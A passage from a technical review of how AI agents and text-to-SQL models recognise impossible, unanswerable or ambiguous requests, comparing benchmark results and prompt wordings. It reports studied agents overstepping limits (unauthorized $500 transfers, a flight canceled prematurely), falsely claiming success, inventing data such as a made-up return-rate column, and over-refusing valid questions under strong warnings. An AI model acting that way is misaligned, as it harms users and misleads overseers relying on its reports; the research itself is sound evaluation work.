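In the paper's introduction, the "average" rate falls from 54.6% to 17.5%. In the results, these are the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone and for one pair, in which GPT-5.5 planned for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The mean was 49.4% for the nine single models and 11.9% for the eight pairs, a drop of about the same size.

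The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor, which changed the rate by five points at most. Strangely, the two models that were worst at stopping on their own became the best planners. Perhaps they could already recognize a missing tool but stopped accounting for it once they started calling other tools. Or they may have stopped more often as planners, whether or not the task was possible.

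The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. They report a combined score for each pair, but for the possible tasks they used the executor's success rate when it worked alone. That assumes the planner never blocks a task the executor could have done, so a planner that refused everything would have a false continue rate of 0% and get the highest combined score.

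The method is still worth trying because it uses few tokens. With Qwen3.5-122B as the planner, a correct stop took about 1,200 to 1,300 tokens, roughly half of what the same model used alone. Before adopting it, a developer would need to run the planner on tasks the agent can already do and count how many it rejects.

A separate check also needs a definition of "can do". In *CURA* (2026), a paper on runtime alarms for agents that operate a computer, a feasibility step ends with a call to either "report_feasible" or "report_infeasible". The prompt tells the agent that internet access and Python make most tasks possible, but only through workarounds, which do not count as genuine success. The agent must judge whether it can do the task through the graphical interface alone. This rule is reasonable for testing whether an application has a feature, but an employee who wants a chart may be happy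 with one drawn in Python, so the template should say which substitutes are acceptable.

### What counts as continuing

The false continue rate depends partly on how a model words its reply. Cheng and colleagues counted a run as stopped if the final response contained STOP or an equivalent phrase, such as a statement that the required tool was unavailable. They counted everything else as continuing, which could include a reply that described the difficulty and suggested alternatives without plainly refusing.

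This may explain part of the result for Llama 3.1. In runs where the model called no tools, the 70B version ended with an explicit refusal 80–88% of the time, and the 405B version only 63–76%. In its other no-tool runs, the 405B version tended to offer partial answers or conditional suggestions. A person might have found some of these replies honest enough, but a program that looks for the word STOP would still treat them as answers.

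The paper also reports that models "correctly completed" hundreds of the impossible tasks, from 223 for GPT-5.5 to 678 for Qwen3.5-9B. These figures match the number of runs in which each model continued. For example, GPT-5.5 continued on 23.8% of the 445 BFCL tasks, or 106, and the paper lists 106 successes. If every continued run had succeeded, there would have been no failed runs from which to calculate the paper's figure for tokens used in failures. The counts therefore seem to show how often models continued, and the number of correct answers is unknown.

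The researchers examined 100 of these runs by hand and found that in 91 the model gave a final answer without using any required tool. They suspect that some models had memorized answers from the public datasets. Another explanation is that a model can do some of the tasks unaided, such as defining a word without a dictionary. The STOP prompt forbids answering without the required tools in either case. This rule is sensible because, although a model's definition from memory is probably correct, it would have to make up an account balance it hadn't looked up.

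### The cost for feasible tasks

FeasiGen doesn't report how many valid requests the STOP prompt causes models to refuse. The paper's appendix gives each model a single score for handling both feasible and infeasible tasks correctly, and GPT-5.5 had the highest among single models at 61.2%. A feasible task counts as a failure whether the model refused it or tried and got it wrong. FeasiGen also doesn't compare these results with a run without the prompt.

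GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the models most likely to stop, also completed the fewest of the original tasks (51.1% and 50.1%, compared with 56.5–59.6% for the others). They may have refused some tasks they could have done, or they may just have been worse at the tasks.

An older experiment shows how large the drawback can be. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks using working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a software development platform. A few tasks were impossible, such as finding the shop's contact number when the site didn't list one. The prompt included an instruction to answer "N/A" if the agent believed the task was impossible.

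With the hint, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When the researchers removed that one sentence, its success rate rose from 8.6% to 13.0% on feasible tasks but fell from 77.8% to 44.4% on impossible ones. Across the 776 feasible and 36 impossible tasks, the hint therefore led to 34 fewer completed tasks and 12 more correct refusals. GPT-4 would have failed most of the tasks it wrongly gave up on even without the hint.

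The same hint raised the weaker model, GPT-3.5, from 8.3% to 58.3% success on impossible tasks, and its success on feasible tasks did not fall.

The WebArena hint relies only on the agent's belief about whether the task is possible. An agent that can't find a button on a website may reasonably believe that the task is impossible, even though the button is on another page. The STOP prompt instructs the agent to compare the task with a complete list of tools, which makes that mistake less likely.

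Results from AgentAbstain support this distinction, because its paired tasks measure both kinds of error. In the pairs that differed only in a missing tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every impossible task whose possible version they had completed. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 declined 77.8% and GPT-5.1 only 46.4%, according to Liu and colleagues. Gemini got both versions right in 96.7% of the pairs. A model can therefore recognize a missing tool without turning away many valid requests, but this ability varies a great deal between models.

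### Feasibility on a screen

An agent that operates a phone or a desktop computer can click and type anywhere, so it can learn very little from its list of tools about whether a task is possible. It has to judge that from the screen. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested this with screenshots from Android phones. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as one to click the BBC News icon to send an email. Others didn't match the screen, such as one to add the second product to the cart when the screen showed only one.

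Each agent was tested with its usual prompt and with a version that added two sentences telling it to verify that the request was logical and consistent with what it could see, and to end the task with a failure status if it wasn't. The table shows how often agents did the right thing without and with these sentences.

| Model | Contradictory instruction | Instruction that doesn't match the screen | Feasible instruction |
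|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4% → 51% | 1% → 48% | 76% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% → 59% | 12% → 42% | 70% → 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9% → 47% | 7% → 37% | 77% → 77% |
| OS-Atlas | 4% → 7% | 3% → 7% | 60% → 54% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 0% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 84% → 84% |

GPT-5 almost never stopped until the prompt told it to check whether its tools could do the task, and the check didn't hurt its performance on feasible instructions. This is a much better balance than GPT-4 achieved in 2023. But each feasible instruction called for a single action, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5 would behave on long tasks like those in WebArena.

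The prompt had little effect on OS-Atlas and AgentCPM-GUI, which were built specifically to operate interfaces. Huang and colleagues suggest that such agents' training puts more weight on producing an action. They also saw agents click even when the agents' reasoning had mentioned a conflict. Adjusting the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-32B while it ran raised its scores on the two kinds of impossible instruction to 84% and 71%, but this requires access to the model's weights, which users of GPT-5 or Claude don't have.

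Some of the remaining errors may be harmless. For example, one instruction is to click a red email icon, but the icon is blue. The only correct response is to stop, though many users would rather the agent clicked the icon.

### Problems that appear partway through

A check at the start can't detect a problem that becomes visible only later. Huang and colleagues also wrote 50 longer tasks with this kind of problem. For example, the agent might have to open a page before it could see that the item it needed was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of these tasks correctly with its usual prompt and 12% with the feasibility prompt.

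Agents often keep searching even when a task is impossible. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, although the site dates from 2005. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling without recognizing that no such video could exist.

Other agents invent what they need. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) selected moments in agents' runs when a mistake was likely, gave different models everything the agent had seen up to that point, and asked for the next action. A second LLM then judged whether the action was faithful to the evidence, incomplete or hallucinated. When the goal was unachievable, models hallucinated in 35% to 65% of cases, and most did worse than in any other situation tested. A typical error was trying to click a button that didn't exist.

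These rates are approximate, since the judge agreed with human reviewers on only about three-quarters of a sample, and newer versions of all the models exist. But the agents had enough evidence, because Zhang and colleagues chose only frozen moments in which the screen already showed what was needed for a correct decision.

An agent can also wrongly assume that its previous step succeeded. In one MIRAGE-Bench case, an agent had to send messages about passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. Its attempt to switch to Mark's conversation failed, and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent assumed that the switch had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike.

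For an agent that can change things, the timing of the feasibility check matters as much as its result. Liu and colleagues describe seven models that canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but made unauthorized $500 transfers anyway. The template should require a new feasibility check before any action the agent can't undo.

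The agent's final message is weak evidence that the task was possible. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the software. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. Some agents read the data, changed nothing and reported that the job was done. LLM judges were more likely to accept a run as complete if it ended with a confident message, so asking a second model to read the transcript is not a reliable check.

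*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) found the same problem on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text reported finishing in at least 99% of runs, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported finishing in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had also failed.

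In one of the runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order. The order status would have shown that the return had failed. A template can tell the agent to reread whatever it tried to change and confirm the change before reporting success, or a program can do this check instead.

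## Checking a question against a database, and how strongly to word the warning

Checking the available tools won't catch the problem with the return-rate question, because the sales agent has the only tool it needs, one that runs SQL. The database lacks a column needed for the answer, and the agent can discover that only by comparing the question with the schema.

### From a question to SQL

To write SQL, a model first works out which tables and columns the words in the question refer to, a step called schema linking. It then splits a complicated question into simpler ones and writes the code. Missing data should become apparent during schema linking. For example, in "Return rate by region in Q3", "region" matches a column in the orders table, and "Q3" matches the order dates. The return rate is the number of returned orders divided by the number of orders. The model can count the orders,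 but no column records which ones were returned.

An agent that stops at this point can name the missing record. If it keeps going, it may write something like this:

```
SELECT region,
       100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN amount < 0 THEN 1 ELSE 0 END)
             / COUNT(*) AS return_rate
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2025-07-01' AND order_date < '2025-10-01'
GROUP BY region;
```

The code counts every negative amount as a return. It runs without an error because all its columns exist, and the employee gets a percentage for each region under the heading "return_rate", a name the model made up. *Never the Number* (2026) describes such a result as "indistinguishable at the interface from a correct answer". The problem is older than current models, as Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Know What I don’t Know* that systems of the time wrote a "plausible" SQL query for any question.

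Inventing a column, such as orders.returned, would be better because the database would reject the query. That error is good evidence of missing data, but many systems send it back to the model and ask for a correction. *Query Carefully* allowed up to three retries on a cancer research database. On answerable questions, the retries eliminated database errors but led to more wrong results. The retry prompt told the model to correct the SQL and didn't mention that the question might be unanswerable. On the sales database, a prompt like that could easily lead the agent to replace the invented column with the negative amounts. A safer retry prompt would also let the agent report that the column doesn't exist.

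Not every gap is visible in the schema:

| What is missing | Example | Where the agent can see the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A column | "Return rate by region in Q3" | In the schema |
| A link between tables | "Best-selling product", if a products table existed but no column connected it to orders | In the schema, when the agent tries to join the tables |
| A value | "Q3 orders in the North region", if the only regions are East and West | Only in the data |
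| A condition | "Total orders for that week" | Only in the question and the conversation |

A missing value is easy to overlook because the SQL is correct. If the database has no region called North, a count of orders in that region returns zero, which looks like a real finding. The template could list the region names, or the agent could look them up before it filters by one.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of database conversations, defines unanswerable and ambiguous questions by counting correct SQL queries. Let f(q, D, K) be the set of SQL queries that correctly answer question q on database D, given background knowledge K, such as a company's definitions. Two queries count as different if they would return different results on some version of the data. The question is unanswerable if f(q, D, K) is empty and ambiguous if it contains two or more different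 queries.

The question "Who are our best customers?" has at least two readings that the database can answer. If K defines "best" as highest spending, only one remains. If another line in the same prompt defines "best" by number of orders, the question is ambiguous again. The question about the return rate has no reading that the database can answer, and a definition would help only if the database recorded returns under another name.

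### Three prompts and 1,800 pairs of questions

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models notice a problem with a question, and how often a warning makes them reject a question that is fine. The researchers took 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of database questions with matching SQL, and paired each with a flawed version that was either unanswerable or ambiguous. For eight of the nine kinds of flaw, GPT-5.1 rewrote the question to add exactly one flaw. A second model and then human reviewers rejected most of the 15,192 candidate rewrites. For the ninth kind, the researchers kept the question and hid part of the schema needed to answer it.

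Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions with each of three prompts. Every prompt contained the schema and the question, and requested JSON with a "sql" field, which could be null, and a "reason" field. They differed in the warning:

- **No warning.** The prompt just asks for SQL that answers the question.
- **Mild warning.** The prompt adds that the question "may contain errors" and that the model must assess its validity before answering. The JSON has an extra field, "is_valid".
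- **Strong warning.** The prompt states that the question is "logically flawed and contains incorrect premises". It tells the model to examine the assumptions and explain the problem, and it also has the "is_valid" field.

Two LLM judges scored the responses to flawed questions, and their scores agreed closely with those of human reviewers. These are the averages for the 16 models:

| | No warning | Mild warning | Strong warning |
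|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions: model noticed a flaw | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Flawed questions: model identified the right flaw | 31.1% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| Flawed questions: model withheld SQL (score out of 100) | 17.7 | 63.5 | 93.6 |
| Valid questions: model wrote SQL | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Valid questions: model called the question valid | not asked | 82.6% | 32.1% |

Without a warning, models missed about two-thirds of the flaws, even though the output format allowed them to leave the SQL field empty. They also often wrote SQL after noticing a problem. For example, one question asked how many serious allergies a patient had, but the database didn't record severity. GPT-5.4 explained this in the "reason" field, then wrote SQL that counted all of the patient's allergies. If an agent runs the SQL and shows the user only the result, the user won't see that explanation.

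The mild warning more than doubled the rate at which models detected flaws, but it lowered the share of valid questions they wrote SQL for by 8.5 percentage points. With the strong warning, models caught most of the remaining flaws but wrote SQL for only about half of the valid questions.

Lin and colleagues made the strong warning false for every valid question to see whether models would contradict it. The prompt also leaves out the sentence asking for SQL, so some models may have left the field empty because the prompt asked only for an explanation. That can't be the whole reason, since these models also called most of the valid questions invalid.

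A developer would not normally attach such a claim to every question, but milder wording, such as "Find the problem with this question before you answer", can also presuppose a fault. The PERMISSION lines in the sales template are closer to the mild warning. They state that the database can't answer every question, which is true whatever the employee asks.

The warnings did not make the SQL that models wrote less accurate. On 1,726 valid questions with a reliable reference result, that SQL was correct 72% of the time with no warning or a mild one, and 76% with the strong one. But models wrote SQL for fewer questions, so the share of all these questions that they answered correctly fell from 71% with no warning to 65% with the mild one and 40% with the strong one. Between the mild and strong warnings, the share of questions with any SQL fell by 38 percentage points and the share with correct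 SQL fell by 25, so about two-thirds of the lost SQL would have been correct.

### Large differences between models

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of flawed questions in which the model noticed a flaw, and the second is the share of valid questions for which it wrote SQL.

| Model | No warning | Mild warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% / 100% | 70.6% / 99.5% | 92.3% / 94.1% |
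| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% / 98.4% | 67.3% / 96.9% | 85.3% / 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% / 98.4% | 48.1% / 96.5% | 89.2% / 90.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% / 100% | 71.7% / 95.5% | 93.2% / 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1% / 99.9% | 70.2% / 89.2% | 98.1% / 21.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.7% / 99.8% | 58.6% / 98.7% | 96.0% / 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% / 93.8% | 89.8% / 45.5% | 97.8% / 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% / 99.2% | 72.3% / 73.7% | 96.8% / 0.4% |

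With the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 71% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for almost every valid question. Qwen3.5-397B detected about as many but refused a quarter of the valid questions. With the strong warning, Qwen wrote SQL for only about 7 of the 1,800. One question it refused was how many tweets had been posted on Wednesday, from a table with a Weekday column. Its reason was that the schema didn't prove whether the table stored the day's full name or an abbreviation.

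Even with the mild warning, DeepSeek V3.2 rejected more than half of the valid questions. The newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote SQL for 92.6% of them with the same prompt, but it detected only 62.5% of the flaws. A developer who changes models should therefore test the warning again on both valid and flawed questions.

Under the strong warning, Llama 4 Maverick called only 36.3% of the valid questions valid. It usually accepted the false claim but wrote SQL anyway, so it appears to combine high detection with few refusals. How many valid questions are lost depends on which field the software uses. If it runs any SQL it receives, 3% are lost, but if it checks "is_valid" first, as it might check "status" in the sales template, 64% are lost.

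On flawed questions, models usually acted in line with their own judgment of whether the question was valid. When they called a flawed question invalid, they withheld SQL entirely 94% of the time, and when they called it valid, they wrote SQL 99.9% of the time. The main weakness is therefore in recognizing the flaw. This fits the warning in *LatentRefusal* (2026) that prompted refusal can fail exactly when the model hallucinates. The paper proposes reading the model's internal activity instead.

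Without a warning, the newer GPT and Claude Opus models noticed more flaws than the older ones. Detection rose from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.2% for Opus 5.5. But it fell from 42.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 24.7% for the newer V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 was the best of the 16 models and still missed about half of the flaws. With the mild warning, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol was not statistically significant.

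### Contradictions are easier to notice than ambiguity

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of flaw. These are the results with the mild warning:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Model noticed a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions contradict each other | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 97.2% |
| Question contradicts the schema | An actor's email address, which no column holds | 92.3% |
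| SQL can't express the task | A forecast of next Wednesday's tweets | 90.0% |
| Answer needs outside facts | Oscar nominations, which the database doesn't record | 86.1% |
| A concept has no definition in the data | "Impactful reviews" | 75.7% |
| A condition is missing | Prices on "that day", with no date given | 61.1% |
| Part of the schema is hidden | A character's powers, with no table linking the two | 58.6% |
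| Ambiguity | The product with the "highest sales" | 24.2% |
| Unclear intent | "What is the situation with their followers" | 19.3% |

Models did best when part of the question conflicted with the schema or with another part of the question. An ambiguous question contains no such conflict. For example, "highest sales" could mean the most orders, the most units, or the most revenue before or after discounts, and the database has columns to support each reading. Once a model finds one suitable set of columns, nothing obvious prompts it to look for another.

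The return-rate question most resembles the one about an actor's email address, so a developer might expect models to flag it about 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, because models noticed the problem in only 59% of the questions where part of the schema was hidden, even though columns or tables were missing there too. Missing data may have been easier to notice when GPT-5.1 rewrote a question to ask for it than when it was hidden from an otherwise suitable database. Some of the questions with hidden tables may also have still been answerable another way, because this group did not go through the same review as the others.

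Second, the sales database has a tempting substitute for the missing data, because negative amounts can be mistaken for returns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a similar mistake on the question about serious allergies when it searched the allergy descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe" and assumed they indicated severity. Models detected the problem in 76% of questions of this kind.

Some of the missed refusals would do little harm. When asked for the episode that both won and lost an award, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote SQL that looked for episodes with both results. If the data are consistent, the query returns nothing, which is correct even without an explanation. When asked for "all the titles" in a database with songs and albums, Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the ambiguity and returned both sets in one list. The benchmark counts this as a failure to withhold SQL, though some users would prefer the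 list to a clarifying question.

### From silent assumptions to over-reading the schema

Lin and colleagues also studied how models went wrong on flawed questions. They sampled 8,000 failures, which included SQL that a model should have withheld and refusals that named the wrong flaw. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then checked the failures for four causes, and a cause counted only if both models found it.

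Without a warning, 81% of the failures involved an unsupported assumption, such as an invented threshold or a substitute column. With the strong warning, that share fell to 31%, and misreading the schema or the sample data became the main cause, rising from 1.5% of failures to 58%. The model treated a few sample rows as the whole database or claimed that a column was missing when the schema listed it. The mild warning's results were in between.

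These percentages are shares of the failures, and the strong warning produced far fewer failures overall. The number of over-reading cases still rose, from 67 among the 4,587 sampled failures without a warning to 569 among the 980 with the strong one.

Most of the failures under the strong warning were probably refusals with the wrong explanation, since models returned no SQL for nearly all of the flawed questions. If the "missing" field in the sales template has the same error, an employee who asks an ambiguous question may be told that a column is missing and go looking for data that the company already has.

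Over-reading also causes false refusals, sometimes even when the prompt contains no warning. One valid question was when "Roma" hosted the Olympic Games. Claude Opus 5.5 refused because Roma wasn't in the city table, but it had seen only a sample of the rows. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro also noticed that Roma was missing from the sample, but wrote the SQL anyway, expecting an empty result if the city wasn't in the table.

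An agent with a database tool can avoid this mistake by looking up the city, which the models in this experiment could not do. A template that includes sample rows should label them as a sample and instruct the agent to check the table before it reports a value as missing.

### The cost when most questions are valid

Half of the questions in PremiseSQL are flawed. With the mild warning, 80% of the questions that models called invalid were actually flawed, compared with 59% with the strong warning. The share of flawed questions is likely to be much smaller in ordinary use, so false alarms matter more there.

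If 100 of 1,000 questions are flawed, models given the mild warning would detect about 67 of them (67.2%) and fail to recognize about 157 of the 900 valid questions as valid (17.4%). With the strong warning, they would detect about 93 flawed questions and fail to recognize about 611 valid ones as valid.

| 1,000 questions, 100 of them flawed | Mild warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions flagged | 67 | 93 |
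| Valid questions flagged | 157 | 611 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 13% |

The calculation is approximate because it combines two measures. Judges decided whether a model noticed a flaw, but the figure for valid questions comes from the model's own "is_valid" field. If software ignores that field and counts a refusal only when the model writes no SQL, the mild warning loses about 87 valid questions and the strong one about 429.

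Counting withheld SQL also allows a comparison with the prompt that has no warning, which stops about 18 of the flawed questions and 11 of the valid ones. The mild warning stops about 46 more flawed questions and 76 more valid ones, or fewer than two valid questions for each extra flawed one. Compared with the mild warning, the strong warning stops only 30 more flawed questions and another 342 valid ones, or about 11 valid questions for each extra flawed one.

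The strong warning is therefore worth using only if a misleading answer does at least 11 times as much harm as a false refusal. That could be true in a hospital, but probably not for a sales report. *TrustSQL* (2024) builds a similar judgment into its scoring through a penalty.

If 20% of questions are flawed, as in the commercial product mentioned earlier, about half of the flags are correct with the mild warning and about a quarter with the strong one. The choice of model can make an even bigger difference. If 100 of 1,000 questions were flawed, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the mild warning would flag about 71 of them and only 9 of the 900 valid ones.

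These estimates assume that real questions resemble those in the benchmark. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the benchmark's flaws to fit a definition, one per question. Employees make less tidy mistakes, often more than one at a time, and probably not evenly across the nine categories.

Some of the "valid" questions may also be flawed. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) found errors in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD examples it examined. In 78 examples, the question was ambiguous or didn't specify the expected output. One asked about a "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables had a diagnosis column. A model would be right to refuse such a question, but PremiseSQL would count that as a false refusal. The size of this effect is unknown, because PremiseSQL also draws on Spider and mostly uses a filtered version of BIRD that the audit did not cover.

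The reference answers have a related problem. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) looked at BIRD questions whose results depend on how the question is interpreted. More than 40% of the answers marked wrong on these questions were right under the other interpretation, so the accuracy figures for valid questions may be somewhat too low.

### Adding examples instead of a stronger warning

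Worked examples may help a model detect unanswerable or ambiguous questions with fewer drawbacks than a stronger warning. *Query Carefully* tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, on OncoMX, a cancer database with 25 tables and 106 columns. The test used 99 answerable questions and 80 unanswerable or ambiguous ones written for the study, ten in each of eight categories.

Every prompt included a readable version of the schema, with data types, links between tables and comments explaining the columns. A set of "No-Answer Rules" specified when the model should return the phrase "unanswerable question". Some prompts also had up to five examples of answerable questions with their SQL, examples of unanswerable questions, or both. A program chose the examples most similar to the question.

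With the rules alone, the model identified only 37% of the 80 questions. Adding examples of either answerable or unanswerable questions helped. Answerable examples helped slightly more, averaging 49% compared with 43%, possibly because correct SQL shows the model what the database contains. With both kinds, the model identified almost 80%.

With the rules alone, accuracy on answerable questions was 50%. Adding answerable examples raised it to about 60%, and adding unanswerable examples did not reduce it. This is a better tradeoff than the strong warning in PremiseSQL, although the two studies used different models and questions.

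The results varied by type of question:

- **Missing columns, questions outside the database's subject, and questions that no SQL could answer.** The rules alone caught 60–65% of these, and adding both kinds of example brought detection close to 100%.
- **Missing values.** Detection rose from 30% to 50%. One question asked for genes in "Martian cancer tissues". The schema shows that a column for tissues exists, but not that it contains nothing from Mars.
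- **Missing context.** The rules caught about half of questions such as "What are the genes that cause it?", and both kinds of example raised this to 100%.
- **Unclear comparisons.** With both kinds of example, the model identified 90% of questions such as "Which biomarkers are more reliable?"
- **Ambiguous columns.** The best result was 30%. When asked for "the score" of a gene, the model usually chose one suitable column and didn't notice the others.

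With ten questions in each category, a difference of ten percentage points is a single question. The unanswerable examples came from the same set of 80 questions, excluding only the one being tested, so the model often had very similar examples to follow. A developer starting a new project would not have such a close match for every question. The nearest equivalent would be rejected questions from the agent's own logs, which should become more useful as they accumulate. The experiment doesn't show how much the detailed schema helped, because every prompt included it.

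Definitions of each kind of problem seem to help less than examples. Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models on questions that three of those models had generated from the BIRD and Spider databases. The models correctly classified questions as answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable 42% to 70% of the time. They then had to explain what was wrong with the unanswerable questions, and the table shows how often their explanations were accurate.

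| What the prompt contained | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three broad types | 63.1% | 64.1% |
| Definitions of every category | 61.6% | 67.0% |
| The correct category for the question | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Models could explain a problem well once they knew what it was, but definitions didn't reliably help them find it. This is a reason to doubt that the sales template's list of four problems would help much by itself. The template also makes the agent match each needed fact to a column, which may help more, but the experiment did not test such an instruction. It also did not include any Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models.

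The unanswerable questions that were hardest to explain involved a missing link between tables. For example, a university database listed teachers and courses but not who taught what, so it couldn't answer a question about the professors for a course. Every word in that question matches something in the schema, so an agent that only checks for columns would accept it. For questions that use more than one table, the template should also require the agent to name the column that connects the tables.

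## Handling ambiguous queries

Models often fail to detect that a question is ambiguous, as the PremiseSQL results showed. An agent that does detect several possible meanings in a question such as "Who are our best customers?" still has to decide how to respond.

### Ask, show every reading, assume or refuse

| Response | Reply to "Who are our best customers?" | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Should I rank them by total spending or by number of orders?" | A wrong guess would be costly, or only the user knows the answer |
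| Answer each reading | Two rankings, each with a label | There are few readings, and each is cheap to compute |
| Choose one and state the assumption | One ranking with the heading "By total spending" | One reading is much more likely, and the user can easily correct it |
| Refuse | An explanation of what the agent would need to know | Nobody is there to reply, and the wrong reading could do harm |

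The choice between asking and guessing depends on the probability p that the most likely reading is right, the cost W of a wrong guess and the cost Q of a question. Guessing costs (1 − p) × W on average, so asking is better when

(1 − p) × W > Q

If there is a 0.5 probability that the employee means total spending, the agent should ask when a wrong ranking would be more than twice as bad as having to ask a question. At a probability of 0.9, a wrong ranking would have to be more than ten times as bad to justify asking.

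Stating the assumption makes a wrong guess easier to correct. An employee who sees the heading "By total spending" can ask for a different ranking with one more message. Without the heading, the employee may send gifts to the wrong customers. A stated assumption doesn't help if the agent has already canceled the wrong flight reservation, so the agent should ask before any action it can't undo.

Sometimes the agent has no basis for a guess. Sullutrone and colleagues have a separate category for questions that depend on facts about the user that are missing from both the database and its documentation. On the sales database, "total orders from my customers" would fall into this category because no table links employees to customers. The employee can easily say which customers are theirs. But users can't settle every ambiguity. For example, an employee may not know which of two conflicting table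 headers is correct.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests database agents on ambiguous questions but leaves out ambiguities about how to write the SQL, because many of them don't change the result. An agent can apply a similar filter by running the SQL for each reading of the question and asking the user to clarify only if the results differ.

### How often models choose silently

Xu and colleagues tested whether models state their assumptions, using 204 sets of three requests across 12 databases. In each set, two requests specify different calculations, and the third is otherwise the same but doesn't specify which calculation to use.

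A request for "the average rental price per day" of films is ambiguous. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging each film's daily price gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. Other requests leave it unclear whether to count rows or distinct customers, whether to include ties, or how to handle missing values.

The design shows why a model misses a reading. If the model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one result for the open request, it was able to compute the other reading but didn't report it.

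The prompt included instructions to briefly state any important assumption that the request didn't settle, and to provide SQL for any other reading that the request supported. Even so, in the sets where a model could compute both readings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Across all 204 sets, 38% to 70% of responses mentioned the choice between readings, depending on the model.

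Models could usually compute the readings they left out, and did so correctly in 72% to 94% of cases when asked for the missing reading alone. Some responses mentioned the choice between readings but gave only one result, which at least lets the user ask for the other.

Ambiguity about ties was the hardest to report. Sonnet returned both readings for 68% of the choices about how to average groups, but for only one of the 22 sets about ties. The request doesn't mention ties, and the choice is easy to miss in a line of SQL that limits how many rows come back. If two of the sales company's customers tie for the most orders, the agent may name only one as the best.

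Different readings of the same question can give very different answers. One question from the BIRD collection asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting rows after joining the tables gives 2,260, and counting each account once gives 55.

The instruction to report choices did help. On 55 of the sets, Xu and colleagues also had the models answer the open request five times with a prompt that asked only for SQL. No model's five answers included both readings in more than 14 sets. With the fuller prompt, one response per set from Sonnet included both readings in 34 sets.

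The instruction also had little effect on clear requests. Adding it changed the number of correct answers to these requests by at most nine out of 204 for any model, compared with asking only for SQL. The models almost never described a choice as open when the wording had settled it. A developer therefore loses little by including the instruction, but can't rely on it alone.

### Answering each reading separately

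Since models can usually answer a query under the interpretations they leave out, Xu and colleagues split the work into separate calls. The first call lists the possible interpretations and writes each one as a complete request. The model then answers up to four of these requests with SQL, each in its own call. Code runs the SQL, discards any queries that fail and shows identical results only once.

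The table compares this method with two simpler ones on 111 open requests. Each percentage is the share of returned SQL that was correct on the specific requests.

| Method | Sonnet 5.5: every reading returned | Sonnet 5.5: correct on specific requests | GPT-6 Sol: every reading returned | GPT-6 Sol: correct on specific requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with its reading stated | 0 | 98% | 0 | 83% |
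| One call that can return several answers | 64 | 95% | 47 | 83% |
| List the readings, then answer each | 78 | 96% | 62 | 94% |

The method did less well on AMBROSIA, a public set of ambiguously worded database questions. Sonnet returned every interpretation for 32 of 90 questions, compared with 26 from a single call, and GPT-6 Sol did so for 37, compared with 18. The phrase "best customers" is more like these questions than like a choice between two ways of averaging, so an agent could still miss the ranking the employee wants.

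Xu and colleagues also compared answering every reading with asking a clarifying question, using a simulated user who had one reading in mind. When one in five AMBROSIA questions was ambiguous, answering every reading took 35 fewer user messages per 100 requests. Only 20 of those requests were ambiguous, so the agent that asked must have asked about at least 15 clear ones. The agent that answered every reading made the same mistakes in detecting ambiguity, but they only added an unnecessary result to the reply.

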